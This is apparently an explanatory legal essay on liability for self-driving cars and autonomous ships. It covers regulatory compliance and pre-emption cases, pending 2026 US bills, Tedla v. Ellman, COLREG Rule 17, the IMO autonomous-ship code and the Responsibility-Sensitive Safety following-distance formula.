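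The California Supreme Court considered how much weight custom should have in a design-defect case in *Kim v. Toyota* (2018). William Kim swerved on a wet mountain road, lost control of his 2005 Tundra pickup and went off the road. He argued that the truck was defective because electronic stability control was only an option. Toyota presented evidence that no competitor fitted it as standard on comparable pickups, and the jury found for Toyota.

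The court upheld the verdict. Evidence of custom is admissible if it helps jurors judge the design, for instance by showing what a safer alternative would cost or how it would affect the truck's usefulness. It is not admissible merely to show that Toyota behaved as reasonably as its rivals, since under *Barker* reasonable care is no defence to strict liability. A developer of driving software could therefore use its competitors' braking rules as evidence that earlier braking has drawbacks, but it could not win just by showing that everyone's cars drive the same way.

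Some state legislatures give compliance more weight. Under section 768.1256 of the Florida Statutes, a court presumes that a product is not defective if the feature that allegedly caused the harm complied with a relevant government standard. The standard must be designed to prevent that type of harm, and compliance must have been a condition of selling the product. The plaintiff can rebut this presumption, and if the feature did not comply, the court presumes that the product is defective. European Union law has a narrower defence, which covers defects that result from obeying a mandatory legal requirement.

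Florida's presumption has little effect where no standard exists. When McGee crashed there in 2019, no federal standard governed which roads drivers could use a Level 2 system on or how the system should monitor their attention, two of the plaintiffs' main complaints against Tesla. In March 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes but does not regulate cars, was still recommending safety regulations for Level 2 systems, according to Inside Global Tech (2026).

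### Regulators and juries

Regulations lag behind technology, which is one reason to treat them as minimums. Toyota sold stability control as an option on the 2005 Tundra, but the federal requirement did not take full effect until 2011. If compliance always defeated a claim, manufacturers would have had one less incentive to fit it sooner. New rules may now come even more slowly, because a January 2025 executive order requires federal agencies to take ten deregulatory actions for every new regulatory one.

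Manufacturers also influence the rules. In early 2025 NHTSA finalised a requirement for better seat-belt reminders, with deadlines in 2026 and 2027. Industry groups asked for more time, and the agency moved both deadlines to September 2028 (Inside Global Tech). The safety advocate Brooks (2026) complained to a House subcommittee that carmakers keep pushing for delays to a rule on automatic emergency braking. Some delays are justified, since carmakers need years to redesign a vehicle. But a company that lobbied for a later deadline has little credibility when it argues that the deadline shows when a careful company would have acted.

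The opposing argument is that a regulator can consider everyone a design affects, while a jury sees one injured person. Justice Scalia made this argument in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a Supreme Court case about a heart catheter. He wrote that a jury sees the harm a riskier device did but not its benefits, and that "the patients who reaped those benefits are not represented in court". In the earlier motorcycle example, the drivers whom needless braking would injure are not represented either.

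Trucking companies make a similar complaint about hindsight. In a 2026 press release from the Office of Congressman Mike Flood, *Congressman Flood Leads Bicameral Bill Cracking Down on Excessive Trucking Lawsuits*, a trucking lobbyist contends that NHTSA's expert judgement should outweigh trial lawyers' hindsight. The head of another trade group objects to facing 50 standards from 50 state courts. Supporters of safe harbours for AI developers use some of the same arguments.

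These arguments are persuasive when the regulator has weighed the risk in the case. If NHTSA has compared the lives that a braking rule would save with the collisions it would cause, a jury that has heard about one crash is unlikely to do better. But an agency may have left out a precaution because it was expensive to require, the technology was new, or nobody at the agency had considered it. In those cases the jury has no expert judgement to second-guess. Much of the law on pre-emption depends on this distinction.

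### Why Honda won and Mazda lost

Under the US Constitution, federal law overrides conflicting state law, including the judge-made law of negligence and product defects. A manufacturer that pleads pre-emption argues on this basis that the state's law cannot apply, even if the product was dangerous and a safer one would have cost almost nothing. In the ordinary compliance defence, by contrast, the manufacturer cites its compliance as evidence that the product was safe enough.

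Two provisions of the federal vehicle safety statute are in tension. The pre-emption provision bars states from having a safety standard that differs from a federal standard on the same aspect of performance. The savings clause, now 49 U.S.C. § 30103(e), preserves claims that the pre-emption provision might otherwise displace. It says that complying with a federal standard "does not exempt a person from liability at common law". The U.S. Department of Justice set out the original versions of both provisions in its Supreme Court brief in a case about airbags.

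Alexis Geier hit a tree in 1992 while driving a 1987 Honda Accord. She was wearing her seat belt but was seriously injured, and she claimed that the car should have had a driver's airbag. The federal standard in force when Honda built the car required manufacturers to equip only some of their 1987 vehicles with passive restraints, such as airbags and automatic seat belts, which protect people without any action on their part.

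The U.S. Supreme Court's *Geier v. American Honda Motor Company* (2000) ended her claim by five votes to four. Justice Breyer reasoned in three steps:

- The savings clause shows that Congress wanted some injury claims to survive, so the express ban on differing state standards does not cover them.
- The clause defeats the argument that compliance automatically excuses a manufacturer, but it does not protect a claim that actually conflicts with a federal standard.
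- Geier's claim did conflict, because the Department of Transportation had deliberately chosen a mix of devices and a gradual introduction.

The third step depends on the department's reasons. Manufacturers had to put passive restraints in 10% of their cars in the first year, then 25%, then 40%, and finally all of them. The department worried that airbags were expensive and could injure small children, and that drivers might rebel, as they had in the 1970s against cars that would not start until the seat belts were fastened. It wanted experience with several devices before settling on any of them. A state-law duty to put an airbag in every car like Geier's would have prevented that.

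Justice Stevens, dissenting, pointed out that the standard set a minimum share of cars with passive restraints and no maximum, so Honda could have fitted airbags to every Accord without breaking any federal rule. He also doubted that claims filed years after the cars were sold could have disrupted the department's schedule. The majority answered that manufacturers would have had to anticipate such a duty when they designed the cars. In the majority's view, federal law can protect a manufacturer's choice between permitted options, but only if the regulator wanted manufacturers to have that choice.

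Eleven years later the Court had to decide whether every option in a federal standard has this effect. Thanh Williamson died in a head-on collision in an aisle seat of a Mazda minivan, where she had only a lap belt. Two members of her family wore lap-and-shoulder belts and survived. The standard required lap-and-shoulder belts next to the doors but let manufacturers choose either type for inner seats. The California courts relied on *Geier* to dismiss the family's claim.

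In *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the lower courts without dissent. The Department of Transportation had not required shoulder belts in the inner seats, mainly because it thought the benefit did not justify the cost, and it was not trying to preserve a mix of belts. Breyer, again writing for the Court, noted that regulators consider costs in nearly every standard. If deciding that a precaution was too expensive to require were enough to displace state law, almost every federal minimum would become a maximum.

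Honda and Mazda had each chosen an option the standard allowed, and each plaintiff argued that the company should have chosen the safer one. Honda won because a successful claim would have undermined one of the regulator's aims. A developer therefore needs to know why a standard leaves room for choice, and this may not be clear from its text. In both cases the justices examined the explanations the department gave at the time and the government's account of what it had intended.

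### Prior approval and the power to make changes

The catheter in *Riegel* had gone through a much more demanding process. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved that specific device before it went on sale, and reviewers spent an average of 1,200 hours on each such application. The manufacturer could not then change the design in ways that affected safety without the agency's permission. The catheter burst when a doctor inflated it above its rated pressure in Charles Riegel's coronary artery.

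The device statute also expressly bars states from imposing safety requirements that are different from, or additional to, the federal ones. The Court held, by eight votes to one, that a jury verdict on the catheter's design would impose such a requirement. Patients can still sue a manufacturer for breaking the federal requirements, because such a claim adds nothing to them.

In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), by contrast, the Supreme Court ruled against the drug's manufacturer even though the FDA had approved the label. Diana Levine, a musician, went to a clinic with a migraine and received an anti-nausea drug by direct injection. The drug entered an artery and caused gangrene, and surgeons amputated her forearm. The label mentioned this danger but did not tell clinicians to use a slower intravenous drip instead of direct injection. Wyeth argued that it could not add the warning Levine wanted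 while keeping the label the FDA had approved.

The Court rejected Wyeth's argument by six votes to three. FDA rules let manufacturers strengthen a warning first and seek approval afterwards, and Wyeth had no clear evidence that the agency would have refused. Congress had enacted an express pre-emption clause for medical devices but not for prescription drugs. So the FDA's approval of the warning did not relieve Wyeth of responsibility for improving it.

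Current regulation of driverless cars resembles *Wyeth* more than *Riegel*. US carmakers certify their own compliance with federal standards, and NHTSA does not approve a model before it goes on sale. A developer can usually change how a car drives by updating its software, without asking the agency first. Such a developer would struggle to argue that federal law prevented it from making the car brake. The argument would be stronger if a regulator examined each version of the software and prohibited changes without permission, especially if Congress added an express clause like the one for medical devices.

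### What federal standards require of a driverless car

Some of NHTSA's equipment standards assume a human driver, and in 2026 the agency proposed exempting vehicles without manual controls from rules on gear displays, defrosters and windscreen wipers. It also proposed dropping the requirement for hand- or foot-operated brakes in vehicles that no human will ever drive, though they would still have to stop within the same distances. In the proposal, quoted by Inside Global Tech, the agency calls whether a vehicle brakes appropriately in a particular situation "an independent question".

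NHTSA's distinction matters to the pedestrian in the opening example. The car's brakes may have met the standard, but his complaint is that the software didn't use them, and no federal standard on stopping distance covers that decision. The closest federal rule is on automatic emergency braking, which NHTSA issued in 2024 with a deadline of September 2029. It requires new cars and light trucks to brake by themselves when they are about to hit a vehicle or a pedestrian. This minimum crash-avoidance function does not cover most of what a driver has to decide. Rules about right of way, speed and crossing lines remain largely in state traffic codes.

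Violating an equipment standard may be just as irrelevant to a pedestrian's claim. Bode (2026) reports that in September 2026 NHTSA was investigating whether Tesla's driverless Cybercab in Austin, Texas, violated the federal standards. If a driverless car lacked a brake pedal that the standards still required, the violation would help an injured pedestrian's claim no more than a lapsed registration would, because nobody was inside to press the pedal.

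NHTSA also deals with bad driving through recalls. A car can meet every standard and still have a safety defect that its manufacturer must correct. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that Waymo, the leading US robotaxi company, recalled thousands of vehicles after its cars drove through construction zones at speed. In May 2026 NHTSA began investigating crashes involving another developer, Avride, to see how well its cars change lanes and respond to vehicles and obstacles ahead. Because the regulator treats standards and defects separately, a manufacturer can hardly claim that compliance proves its driving software is safe.

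NHTSA may later set standards for driving behaviour. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, said in July 2026 that the agency would seek comments on "behavioral competencies" for automated vehicles and on tests to measure them. He hopes to finalise requirements before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. According to Claims Journal, Morrison wants manufacturers to know with certainty whether a vehicle complies.

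Knowing that a car complies with the regulations would not by itself settle whether its manufacturer is liable. Suppose a future standard requires cars to slow down for pedestrians in the road but not for those waiting at the kerb. If NHTSA left out people at the kerb because testing for them would be expensive, *Williamson* suggests that a jury could still expect a car to slow down for them. If the agency had found that slowing for everyone at the kerb caused more injuries than it prevented, and wanted to keep cars from doing so, a verdict requiring them to slow would probably conflict with federal law under *Geier*.

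### The bills in Congress

The main bill on driverless cars in 2026 was the *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026*, which Representative Bob Latta introduced in the U.S. House in February. It would require a manufacturer to prepare a safety case, meaning claims, backed by arguments and evidence, that its driving system does not present an unreasonable risk. Among other things, the manufacturer would have to explain how the system obeys state traffic laws and how it responds appropriately to pedestrians. Listing these separately is sensible, because the car in the opening example could obey traffic laws and still fail to respond appropriately to pedestrians.

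The bill would stop states from banning the sale of a system that has a safety case, but they would keep their traffic and insurance laws. Complying with its safety-case requirements would not exempt anyone from common-law liability. A substitute text before the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) kept that provision. The wording closely follows the existing savings clause, so a court applying *Geier* would still hold a claim pre-empted if it actually conflicted with a federal decision. A safety case alone looks unlikely to create such a conflict, because the manufacturer writes the case and the regulator has not chosen a design.

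The bill got only as far as a subcommittee, which voted 12 to 11 to send it to the full House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to Congress Docket. Smart Cities Dive (2026) reported that Debbie Dingell, a Democratic co-sponsor, withdrew her support and voted against the draft. Several months later, the committee still had no bipartisan agreement (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026, *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*).

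The BUILD America 250 Act is a $580 billion transport bill that the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee approved by 62 votes to 2 in May. It would require manufacturers of automated trucks to show that their vehicles perform at least as safely as human-driven ones. The existing federal power to displace state truck-safety laws would extend to automated trucks. Sidley's *The BUILD America 250 Act* explains that the provisions would not apply to most robotaxis, which are too small.

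Other proposals would affect injury claims more directly. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *Amendment Offered by Mr. Mast of Florida* (2026) would reverse the savings clause by changing "does not exempt" to "exempts". A manufacturer that met a federal standard would then be immune from common-law claims "for failure to exceed such standard". The U.S. House of Representatives' *Uniform Vehicle Safety Standards Act of 2026* (2026) and the U.S. Senate's *Uniform Vehicle Safety Standards Act of 2026* (2026), both introduced in August, have the same aim. A sponsor's statement on Capitol Releases lists the claims that would survive, including those over manufacturing defects, breach of warranty and failure to meet the federal standards.

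Manufacturers and plaintiffs would probably disagree about what counts as exceeding a standard. On a narrow reading, the immunity applies only to features that a standard already covers. A claim that a car's brakes should stop it in a shorter distance would fail, but a claim that the software should have applied the brakes would survive, because no standard covers that decision. On a broad reading, any precaution that federal law does not require exceeds the standards. The truck rental association quoted in Flood's press release seems to favour the broad reading, since it wants to stop courts from treating optional safety equipment as mandatory. William Kim's claim over stability control would have failed on that reading.

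The narrow reading fits the Mast amendment better, because the amendment ties the immunity to "such standard". Even so, the immunity would expand if NHTSA adopted standards for driving behaviour. A car that passed the agency's pedestrian tests might then be immune from a claim that it should have braked sooner in a situation the tests did not include. According to their official descriptions, the August bills concern how companies "manufacture or equip" a vehicle, so they might not bar a claim that a robotaxi company operated its fleet carelessly.

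The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *Amendment Offered by Mr. Nehls of Texas* (2026) is more limited. It would bar punitive damages, but not compensation, where a trailer's rear guard met federal standards. It would also let the Secretary of Transportation add other standards that rest on "a balancing of competing safety risks". This is closer to the reasoning in *Geier* than the Mast amendment is, because the protection depends on whether a regulator has weighed the risks.

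According to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Detail on T&I Adopted Amendments*, the committee adopted two amendments to the BUILD Act that shield companies from liability, one of which protects car-sharing businesses. The American Trucking Associations, the industry's main lobby group, says the bill also includes language similar to the August proposals.

Congress had not enacted any of these bills by early December 2026, so the savings clause still stood. Any that have not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them in a Congress that Democrats control. *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill* (Wilson, 2026) reports that campaigners want the new majority to abandon the BUILD Act. But Rick Larsen, the Democrat likely to chair the transportation committee, has said he won't start from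 scratch, so the truckers' liability language could return in the next version.

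## When avoiding harm means breaking a rule: Tedla v. Ellman and the collision rules for ships

Honda and Mazda could both have made their cars safer without breaking the law, but a driver sometimes has no legal way to be safer. In the earlier example, a child runs out too close for braking to help, and the car can miss her only by swerving across a solid line.

Judge Lehman's opinion in *Tedla v. Ellman* (1939) dealt with a similar conflict on a New York highway. One Sunday evening in December, Anna Tedla and her brother, John Bachek, were walking east along Sunrise Highway after dark, wheeling baby carriages full of junk and wood from a village incinerator. According to trial testimony, Bachek was carrying a lighted lantern. A car hit them from behind, killing him and injuring her.

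The highway had two roadways with soft grass between them and no footpath. A 1933 statute required pedestrians to keep to the left of the centre line, where they would face oncoming traffic. Tedla and Bachek were walking on the right that Sunday night. A state policeman testified that very few cars were going east, while traffic was very heavy on the westbound roadway to their left, where the statute required them to walk.

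The jury blamed only the driver. On appeal, the defendants argued that the pedestrians were negligent as a matter of law because they had broken the statute, so the judge should not have left the question to the jury. New York still had contributory negligence, so accepting this argument would have defeated the claims completely. Five of the seven judges on the state's highest court rejected it.

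Lehman distinguished statutes by their purpose. Some require a specific safeguard, such as lights on a vehicle. Obeying these statutes cannot add to the danger, so a person who omits the safeguard without an excuse is negligent. Rules of the road tell people where to expect each other. They work in ordinary conditions, but in unusual ones "strict observance may defeat the purpose of the rule". The legislature had put pedestrians on the left for their own safety, and Lehman would not assume that it wanted them there when the left was more dangerous. A pedestrian who ignored the rule without good reason would still be at fault.

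The decision established only that a jury could find that Tedla and Bachek had been careful. It also concerned people who were protecting themselves. But they had not acted in an emergency. They chose their side of the road before the car appeared, much as a developer decides in advance how its cars will behave.

### Crossing the line and staying in lane

The *Restatement (3d) on Torts* (2010) has a general version of this excuse. Section 15 lists five excuses for breaking a statute, and the last applies when obeying the statute would have involved a greater risk of physical harm, to anyone, than breaking it.

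The 1965 Restatement had a similar list, with a separate entry for emergencies. The Climate Change and Public Health Law Site's *The Role of Excuse* gives the example of a driver who moves to the left side of the highway to avoid a child who darts out. In the earlier example, a driver who crosses the solid line to save the child would very probably have an excuse, provided the oncoming lane was clear.

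The driver who stays in lane and hits her has a different protection. Section 16(a) of the newer Restatement treats compliance with a statute only as evidence of care, but under section 16(b), a person cannot be negligent for failing to take a precaution that would have required breaking a statute. This rule is sensible because without it, courts could make people pay damages for obeying the law. A driver waiting at a red light with an ambulance behind him would have to guess whether a jury would later think he should have driven into the junction.

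Together, the two sections leave the choice to the driver, since the law may excuse crossing the line but does not penalise staying in lane. This may not matter much for human drivers, most of whom would try to avoid hitting a child whatever the Restatement provided. It may matter more for developers, who have time to take legal advice before deciding how a vehicle will respond.

Suppose that a car that stays in its lane has a 90% chance of hitting a child and doing $5 million of harm, an expected loss of $4.5 million. If it swerves, there is a 1% chance that it hits an oncoming vehicle its sensors missed, also doing $5 million of harm, so the expected loss is $50,000. Hand's formula strongly favours swerving. But if section 16(b) protects the developer whenever the car keeps to its lane, staying costs the developer nothing, while swerving exposes it to as much as $50,000 in expected damages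 and the expense of proving an excuse. The developer therefore has a financial incentive to make the car stay in its lane, even though it will probably hit the child.

Section 16(b) has limits that reduce this incentive. It protects a defendant only for omitting the illegal precaution, so the child's lawyer could still argue that the car should have been going more slowly past a row of parked cars. It applies to statutes, not to a developer's own instructions. It is also a negligence rule, and the lawyer might claim a design defect instead.

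Courts do not have to follow the Restatement either, and some older authority contradicts it. Lehman quoted a legal encyclopaedia's statement that a person who "too rigidly adheres" to the rules of the road may be at fault if departing from them could have prevented the injury. That situation is close to the child's case, although it was not the issue in *Tedla*.

Geistfeld (2023) offers a way to decide between these positions. He argues that a single principle explains negligence per se, the regulatory compliance defence and implied pre-emption, and that each depends on whether the statute rests on a policy decision relevant to the injury claim. A legislature that bans crossing a solid line has decided that overtaking there is too dangerous, but probably not that drivers should hit children to stay in lane. On this view, a court has little reason to defer to the ban in the child's case,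 and section 16(b) looks too broad if it protects the developer anyway.

### Exceptions in traffic codes

Section 16(b) has no effect if crossing the line is legal in the circumstances. Many American lane rules follow the Uniform Vehicle Code, a model law that states adapt, and require a vehicle to stay in its lane only "as nearly as practicable". In *Leming v. Texas* (2016), the state's highest criminal court interpreted similar wording as allowing a driver to leave the lane to avoid a fallen branch or a cyclist who has strayed from a bike lane. *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues, 2022) applies the same reasoning to pedestrians. It also cites a 1959 California decision, *Guyton v. City of Los Angeles*, under which ordinary care includes swerving if that is a reasonable way to avoid a collision.

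Other rules lack this flexibility. Some states, for example, set absolute speed limits, and a driver who exceeds one to escape a crash may have to plead necessity as a defence to the traffic charge. Florida allows this defence only if the danger was real and imminent, the driver did not intentionally cause it, the driver had no reasonable alternative, and the harm avoided outweighed the harm done.

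Necessity and an excuse under section 15 both help a driver who crosses the line, but neither requires a driver to cross it. Both apply only to a driver who broke the law, so on a literal reading section 16(b) would still protect a car that did nothing. An exception written into the traffic rule helps the child much more, because crossing the line is then legal and a jury can judge the failure to cross like any other failure to take care.

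D'Amato and colleagues propose that developers program automated vehicles to set a traffic rule aside when four conditions hold:

- it is necessary to avoid an imminent collision or reduce its severity
- there is no way to avoid the collision while obeying the rule
- the system predicts that obeying would do greater harm
- the manoeuvre does not breach the duty of care to another road user, a restriction resembling one on the avoidance rule in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a formal model of safe driving.

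Under this proposal, the car would have to cross the line to avoid the child if the other lane was visibly clear. It could not cross into a lane it could not see, because the developer would have no reasonable basis for thinking the swerve would do less harm. The proposal does not bind any court, but a plaintiff could use it to show that a safer design was feasible.

When no collision is imminent, D'Amato and colleagues would have the car obey every explicit rule, even one that human drivers routinely break. This is stricter than *Tedla*, which excused a violation even though the danger on the other roadway was only general. A developer might rely on *Tedla* to argue that matching traffic at 5 miles an hour over the limit is safer than obstructing it. That argument deserves more suspicion from a developer than from a pedestrian, because the developer would be replacing the legislature's speed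 limit with its own for a whole fleet, while Tedla and Bachek made one exception on one evening. D'Amato and colleagues point out that if automated cars obey the traffic code, legislators can change how the cars drive by changing the code. A developer that thinks a rule is harmful can raise it with the regulator.

### A duty to avoid pedestrians

Section 11-504 of the Uniform Vehicle Code goes beyond an exception by requiring every driver to exercise due care to avoid colliding with a pedestrian, "notwithstanding other provisions of this chapter". The California provision described earlier is narrower because it only prevents the pedestrian's duty to yield from cancelling the driver's duty of care.

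In a state that has adopted the model wording, the child's lawyer could argue that the duty to avoid her overrides the ban on crossing the line. The driver who stayed in lane would then have broken the traffic code, and section 16(b) would offer no protection. The defence would reply that due care means care within the other rules, and that the clause does not specify which of them it overrides. The lawyer seems to have the better argument, because "notwithstanding" would have little effect if every other rule still came first. But the clause requires only due care, and a driver who had half a second to react may have taken due care and still failed to avoid her.

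### Two ships on crossing courses

The *Convention on the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea* (1972), usually called COLREG, deals with the conflict more directly. Under Rule 2(a), nothing in the regulations excuses a ship, its owner, master or crew from the consequences of breaking them, or of neglecting a precaution that ordinary seamanship or the special circumstances may require. Rule 2(b) requires due regard to circumstances that may make a departure from the regulations "necessary to avoid immediate danger". A captain who follows the ordinary rules for too long can therefore breach COLREG itself.

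Rule 17 applies this to the ship that has priority. Suppose one cargo ship is heading north and another west, both at 15 knots and 5 nautical miles from the point where their courses cross. Both will reach it in 20 minutes. The compass bearing from each ship to the other stays steady, which Rule 7 treats as a risk of collision. The northbound ship has the other on its starboard (right) side, so it must keep out of the way, normally by turning right in good time and passing behind. The westbound ship is the stand-on ship, and its duties change as the two get closer. The American rule for inland waters, *Action by stand-on vessel (Rule 17)*, sets out these duties in the same way as COLREG.

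At first the westbound ship must keep its course and speed, because the northbound ship is planning its turn around the westbound ship's expected path. If the westbound ship slowed unexpectedly, it could end up in the northbound ship's way.

The westbound ship may act as soon as it becomes apparent that the northbound ship is not taking appropriate action. Under Rule 17(c), quoted in Knowledge of Sea's *COLREG in easy language (Rule 17)*, it should still avoid turning left if circumstances allow. The northbound ship is on its left and may be making a late turn to the right, so a left turn could bring the two ships towards each other.

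Once the ships are so close that the northbound ship cannot prevent a collision alone, the westbound ship must do whatever will best help to avoid one. If the northbound ship needs a mile of separation to get clear, this duty begins a little less than three minutes before impact. The northbound ship must still keep out of the way.

If the car in the opening example followed a similar rule, it would hold its speed while the man waited at the kerb. It could slow down when he looked likely to step out, and it would have to brake once he did. Holding speed at first is harder to justify for a car than for a stand-on ship, because a ship that changes course early can cause the collision that the change was meant to prevent, while a car that slows down early seldom endangers the pedestrian.

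### Dividing the loss

American courts put a heavy burden of proof on a ship that breaks a collision rule. In *The Pennsylvania* (1873), a steamship hit a sailing ship, the *Mary Troop*, in thick fog. The steamship was going too fast, and the *Mary Troop* was ringing a bell when the regulations required a foghorn. The Supreme Court held that a ship that broke a rule meant to prevent collisions must prove that its breach could not have been one of the causes. Proving that it probably was not a cause is not enough. The *Mary Troop*'s owners could not prove this and had to share the loss.

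Tedla would have found the test very hard to meet, because the car would not have hit her if she had been on the other roadway. Under Rule 17, the westbound ship commits a breach if it turns while it should be holding its course, and also if it holds its course after it should have acted. Its owner therefore cannot avoid the *Pennsylvania* burden simply by choosing the more obedient option, as a developer might under section 16(b). Some courts limit the burden to clear duties that leave little room for judgement, so it may not apply to every late turn.

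Until 1975 a finding of fault was expensive, because American admiralty courts divided the loss equally between the parties at fault, even if one was much more to blame. The Supreme Court ended this in *United States v. Reliable Transfer*. A tanker, the *Mary A. Whalen*, had run aground near New York Harbor where a Coast Guard light was out. The trial judge put 75% of the fault on the ship and 25% on the Coast Guard, but the old rule made each bear half the loss. The Court held that each party should pay in proportion to its fault, with equal shares only if the parties are equally to blame or a court cannot fairly measure the difference.

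Suppose the northbound and westbound ships collide, causing $4 million of damage to the northbound ship and $6 million to the westbound ship. A court puts 70% of the fault on the northbound ship for never giving way and 30% on the westbound ship for acting too late. The northbound ship's owner must bear $7 million of the $10 million, so it pays the other owner $3 million. Under the old rule it would have paid $1 million. Proportional division makes it easier for a court to hold the ship with priority liable for reacting late, because the court no longer has to treat the two ships as equally to blame.

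### The code for autonomous ships

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted its first code for autonomous ships in May 2026. The code covers cargo ships that can operate to some degree without human intervention, including remotely operated ones. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), it took effect on 1 July but is not mandatory.

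Under IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026), an autonomous ship should comply with the existing collision rules (COLREG) and has no privilege over conventional ships. Its navigation system should be able to act under COLREG to prevent a collision, and that action should not create another situation with an intolerable risk. The master, who may be ashore in a remote operations centre, is responsible for the ship's safe operation at all times. The people controlling navigation should be able to override the system.

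This lets an injured party identify a human decision-maker, which may not be possible with a driverless car. But the master's responsibility could be partly nominal if the software has three minutes to act and the master is elsewhere. Friedman (2026), in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, saw a contradiction in the draft, which defined autonomous operation as needing no human intervention but also required human oversight. The adopted code has no chapter on liability, so the ordinary law of collisions would have to determine who pays.

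A system also needs adequate information to apply these rules. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Passes Non-Mandatory Safety Code for Autonomous Ships* (2026) reported, based on a February draft, that there was no specific standard yet for interpreting sound signals or radio calls, which most autonomous navigation systems cannot do. If the system on a stand-on ship misses a radio message, it may not detect that the other ship cannot turn.

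The IMO plans to adopt a mandatory code by July 2030 and bring it into force in January 2032. Several delegations called that timetable unrealistic and suggested 2036, according to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026). The committee agreed to collect experience with the voluntary code first and deferred the framework for this to its December 2026 session.

Rule 17 does not specify the distance at which a stand-on ship may or must act. An experienced captain can judge this from the ships and the conditions, but a developer has to give the software some way of deciding. A Marine Link article proposes an annex to COLREG with detection distances, minimum separations and decision points for avoiding action. If the IMO adopted such figures, a developer could more easily show that its ship had acted in time, but it could still be at fault under Rule 2(a) if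 the circumstances called for earlier action.

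## Responsibility-Sensitive Safety: a formal definition of blame for self-driving cars

Developers of self-driving cars also have to express "in time" as a number. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed doing this with a model called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which uses equations to define how a careful car behaves. All three worked at Mobileye, an Intel-owned maker of driver-assistance and self-driving systems. Under RSS, a car that departs from careful behaviour and crashes is responsible for the crash.

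*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* proposes an alternative to proving safety by mileage. It estimates that human driving causes a fatal accident about once in a million hours and that the public would want machines to be a thousand times safer. Demonstrating that level of safety on the road would take about 30 billion miles, and the developer would have to start again whenever it changed the planning software.

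Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is intended as an interpretation of the duty of care in tort law. No driver can guard against everything that others might do. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway, for example, cannot stop the cars around it from steering into it. Careful drivers therefore make reasonable assumptions about how badly other people will drive, which RSS expresses as numbers.

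### The five rules

RSS formalises five rules of common sense:

1. Do not hit someone from behind.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Wait for others to give you the right of way, and do not take it.
4. Be careful where visibility is limited.
5. Avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

The equations define a safe distance along the road and a safe distance across it. Two cars are in a dangerous situation when they are closer than the safe distance in both directions. Cars travelling side by side are too close along the road, but the situation is not dangerous while each stays in its lane. It becomes dangerous if one drifts too close to the other.

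The proper response depends on how the danger arose. A car that drifted sideways must stop drifting, and a car that got too close behind another must brake. Any car that fails to respond properly is responsible for a resulting collision. Both cars can be responsible, but RSS does not assign each a percentage of the blame, unlike a jury applying comparative fault.

*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes RSS as forbidding cars to drive aggressively but allowing them to drive assertively. The permission matters commercially because a car that gave way to every conceivable danger would block traffic.

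### The safe following distance

The rule about hitting someone from behind has the simplest equation. The rear car must leave enough room to stop even if the front car suddenly brakes as hard as anyone could reasonably expect. The minimum gap is:

d = max(0, v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + ρa)² / (2 b_min) − v_f² / (2 b_max))

- d is the minimum safe distance between the front of the rear car and the back of the front car.
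- v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear car and the front car.
- ρ (rho) is the rear car's response time.
- a is the most the rear car might accelerate during that time.
- b_min is the least braking the rear car must then apply.
- b_max is the hardest braking it has to expect from the front car.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (about 45 miles an hour), with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 3 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². The rear car covers 10.4 metres and reaches 21.5 m/s before it starts to brake. It needs another 57.8 metres to stop, for a total of 68.2 metres. The front car stops in 25 metres, so the safe gap is about 43 metres. New drivers learn to leave two or three seconds, according to Mobileye's *RSS Explained* (2019), which at this speed is 40 to 60 metres.

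The answer depends heavily on the assumed braking:

| Hardest braking expected from the front car (b_max) | Least braking by the rear car (b_min) | Safe gap |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 35 m |
| 8 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 43 m |
| 10 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 48 m |
| No limit | 4 m/s² | 68 m |
| 8 m/s² | 6 m/s² | 24 m |

These assumptions can also determine who is to blame. Suppose the rear car is following at 40 metres and accelerating at 3 m/s² when the front car brakes at 8 m/s². The rear car takes half a second to react and then brakes at 4 m/s², the most it can manage with a heavy load. It has no room to swerve, and it hits the front car at about 5 m/s.

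Responsibility for the same collision depends on b_max. If b_max is 8, the rear car is responsible, because it was already closer than 43 metres and should have been braking. If b_max is 6, the 40-metre gap was safe, and the front car is responsible for braking harder than the model allows.

A court would not use a fixed braking rate to decide the case. Florida law, for example, presumes that the rear driver was negligent. D'Amato and colleagues cite a 1985 Florida decision, *Tozier v. Jarvis*, under which the rear driver can rebut the presumption by showing, among other things, that the front car stopped unexpectedly. Whether a stop was unexpected depends on the traffic and the road as well as on how hard the front driver braked.

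Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the figures involves a trade-off. A higher b_max covers more of what drivers really do but makes the car drive more timidly. With no limit, the car has to treat every vehicle ahead as if it were standing still. They want regulators to set the values, which could differ for wet or icy roads and for automated cars with better brakes.

Who chooses the figure would also affect liability. A figure chosen by Mobileye would be a private rule, which under the reasoning in *Fonda* does not determine the company's duty to strangers. If a regulator chose 6 m/s² after weighing collisions against congestion, a manufacturer would have a much stronger argument that a jury should not second-guess that choice.

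### When the car must avoid someone else's mistake

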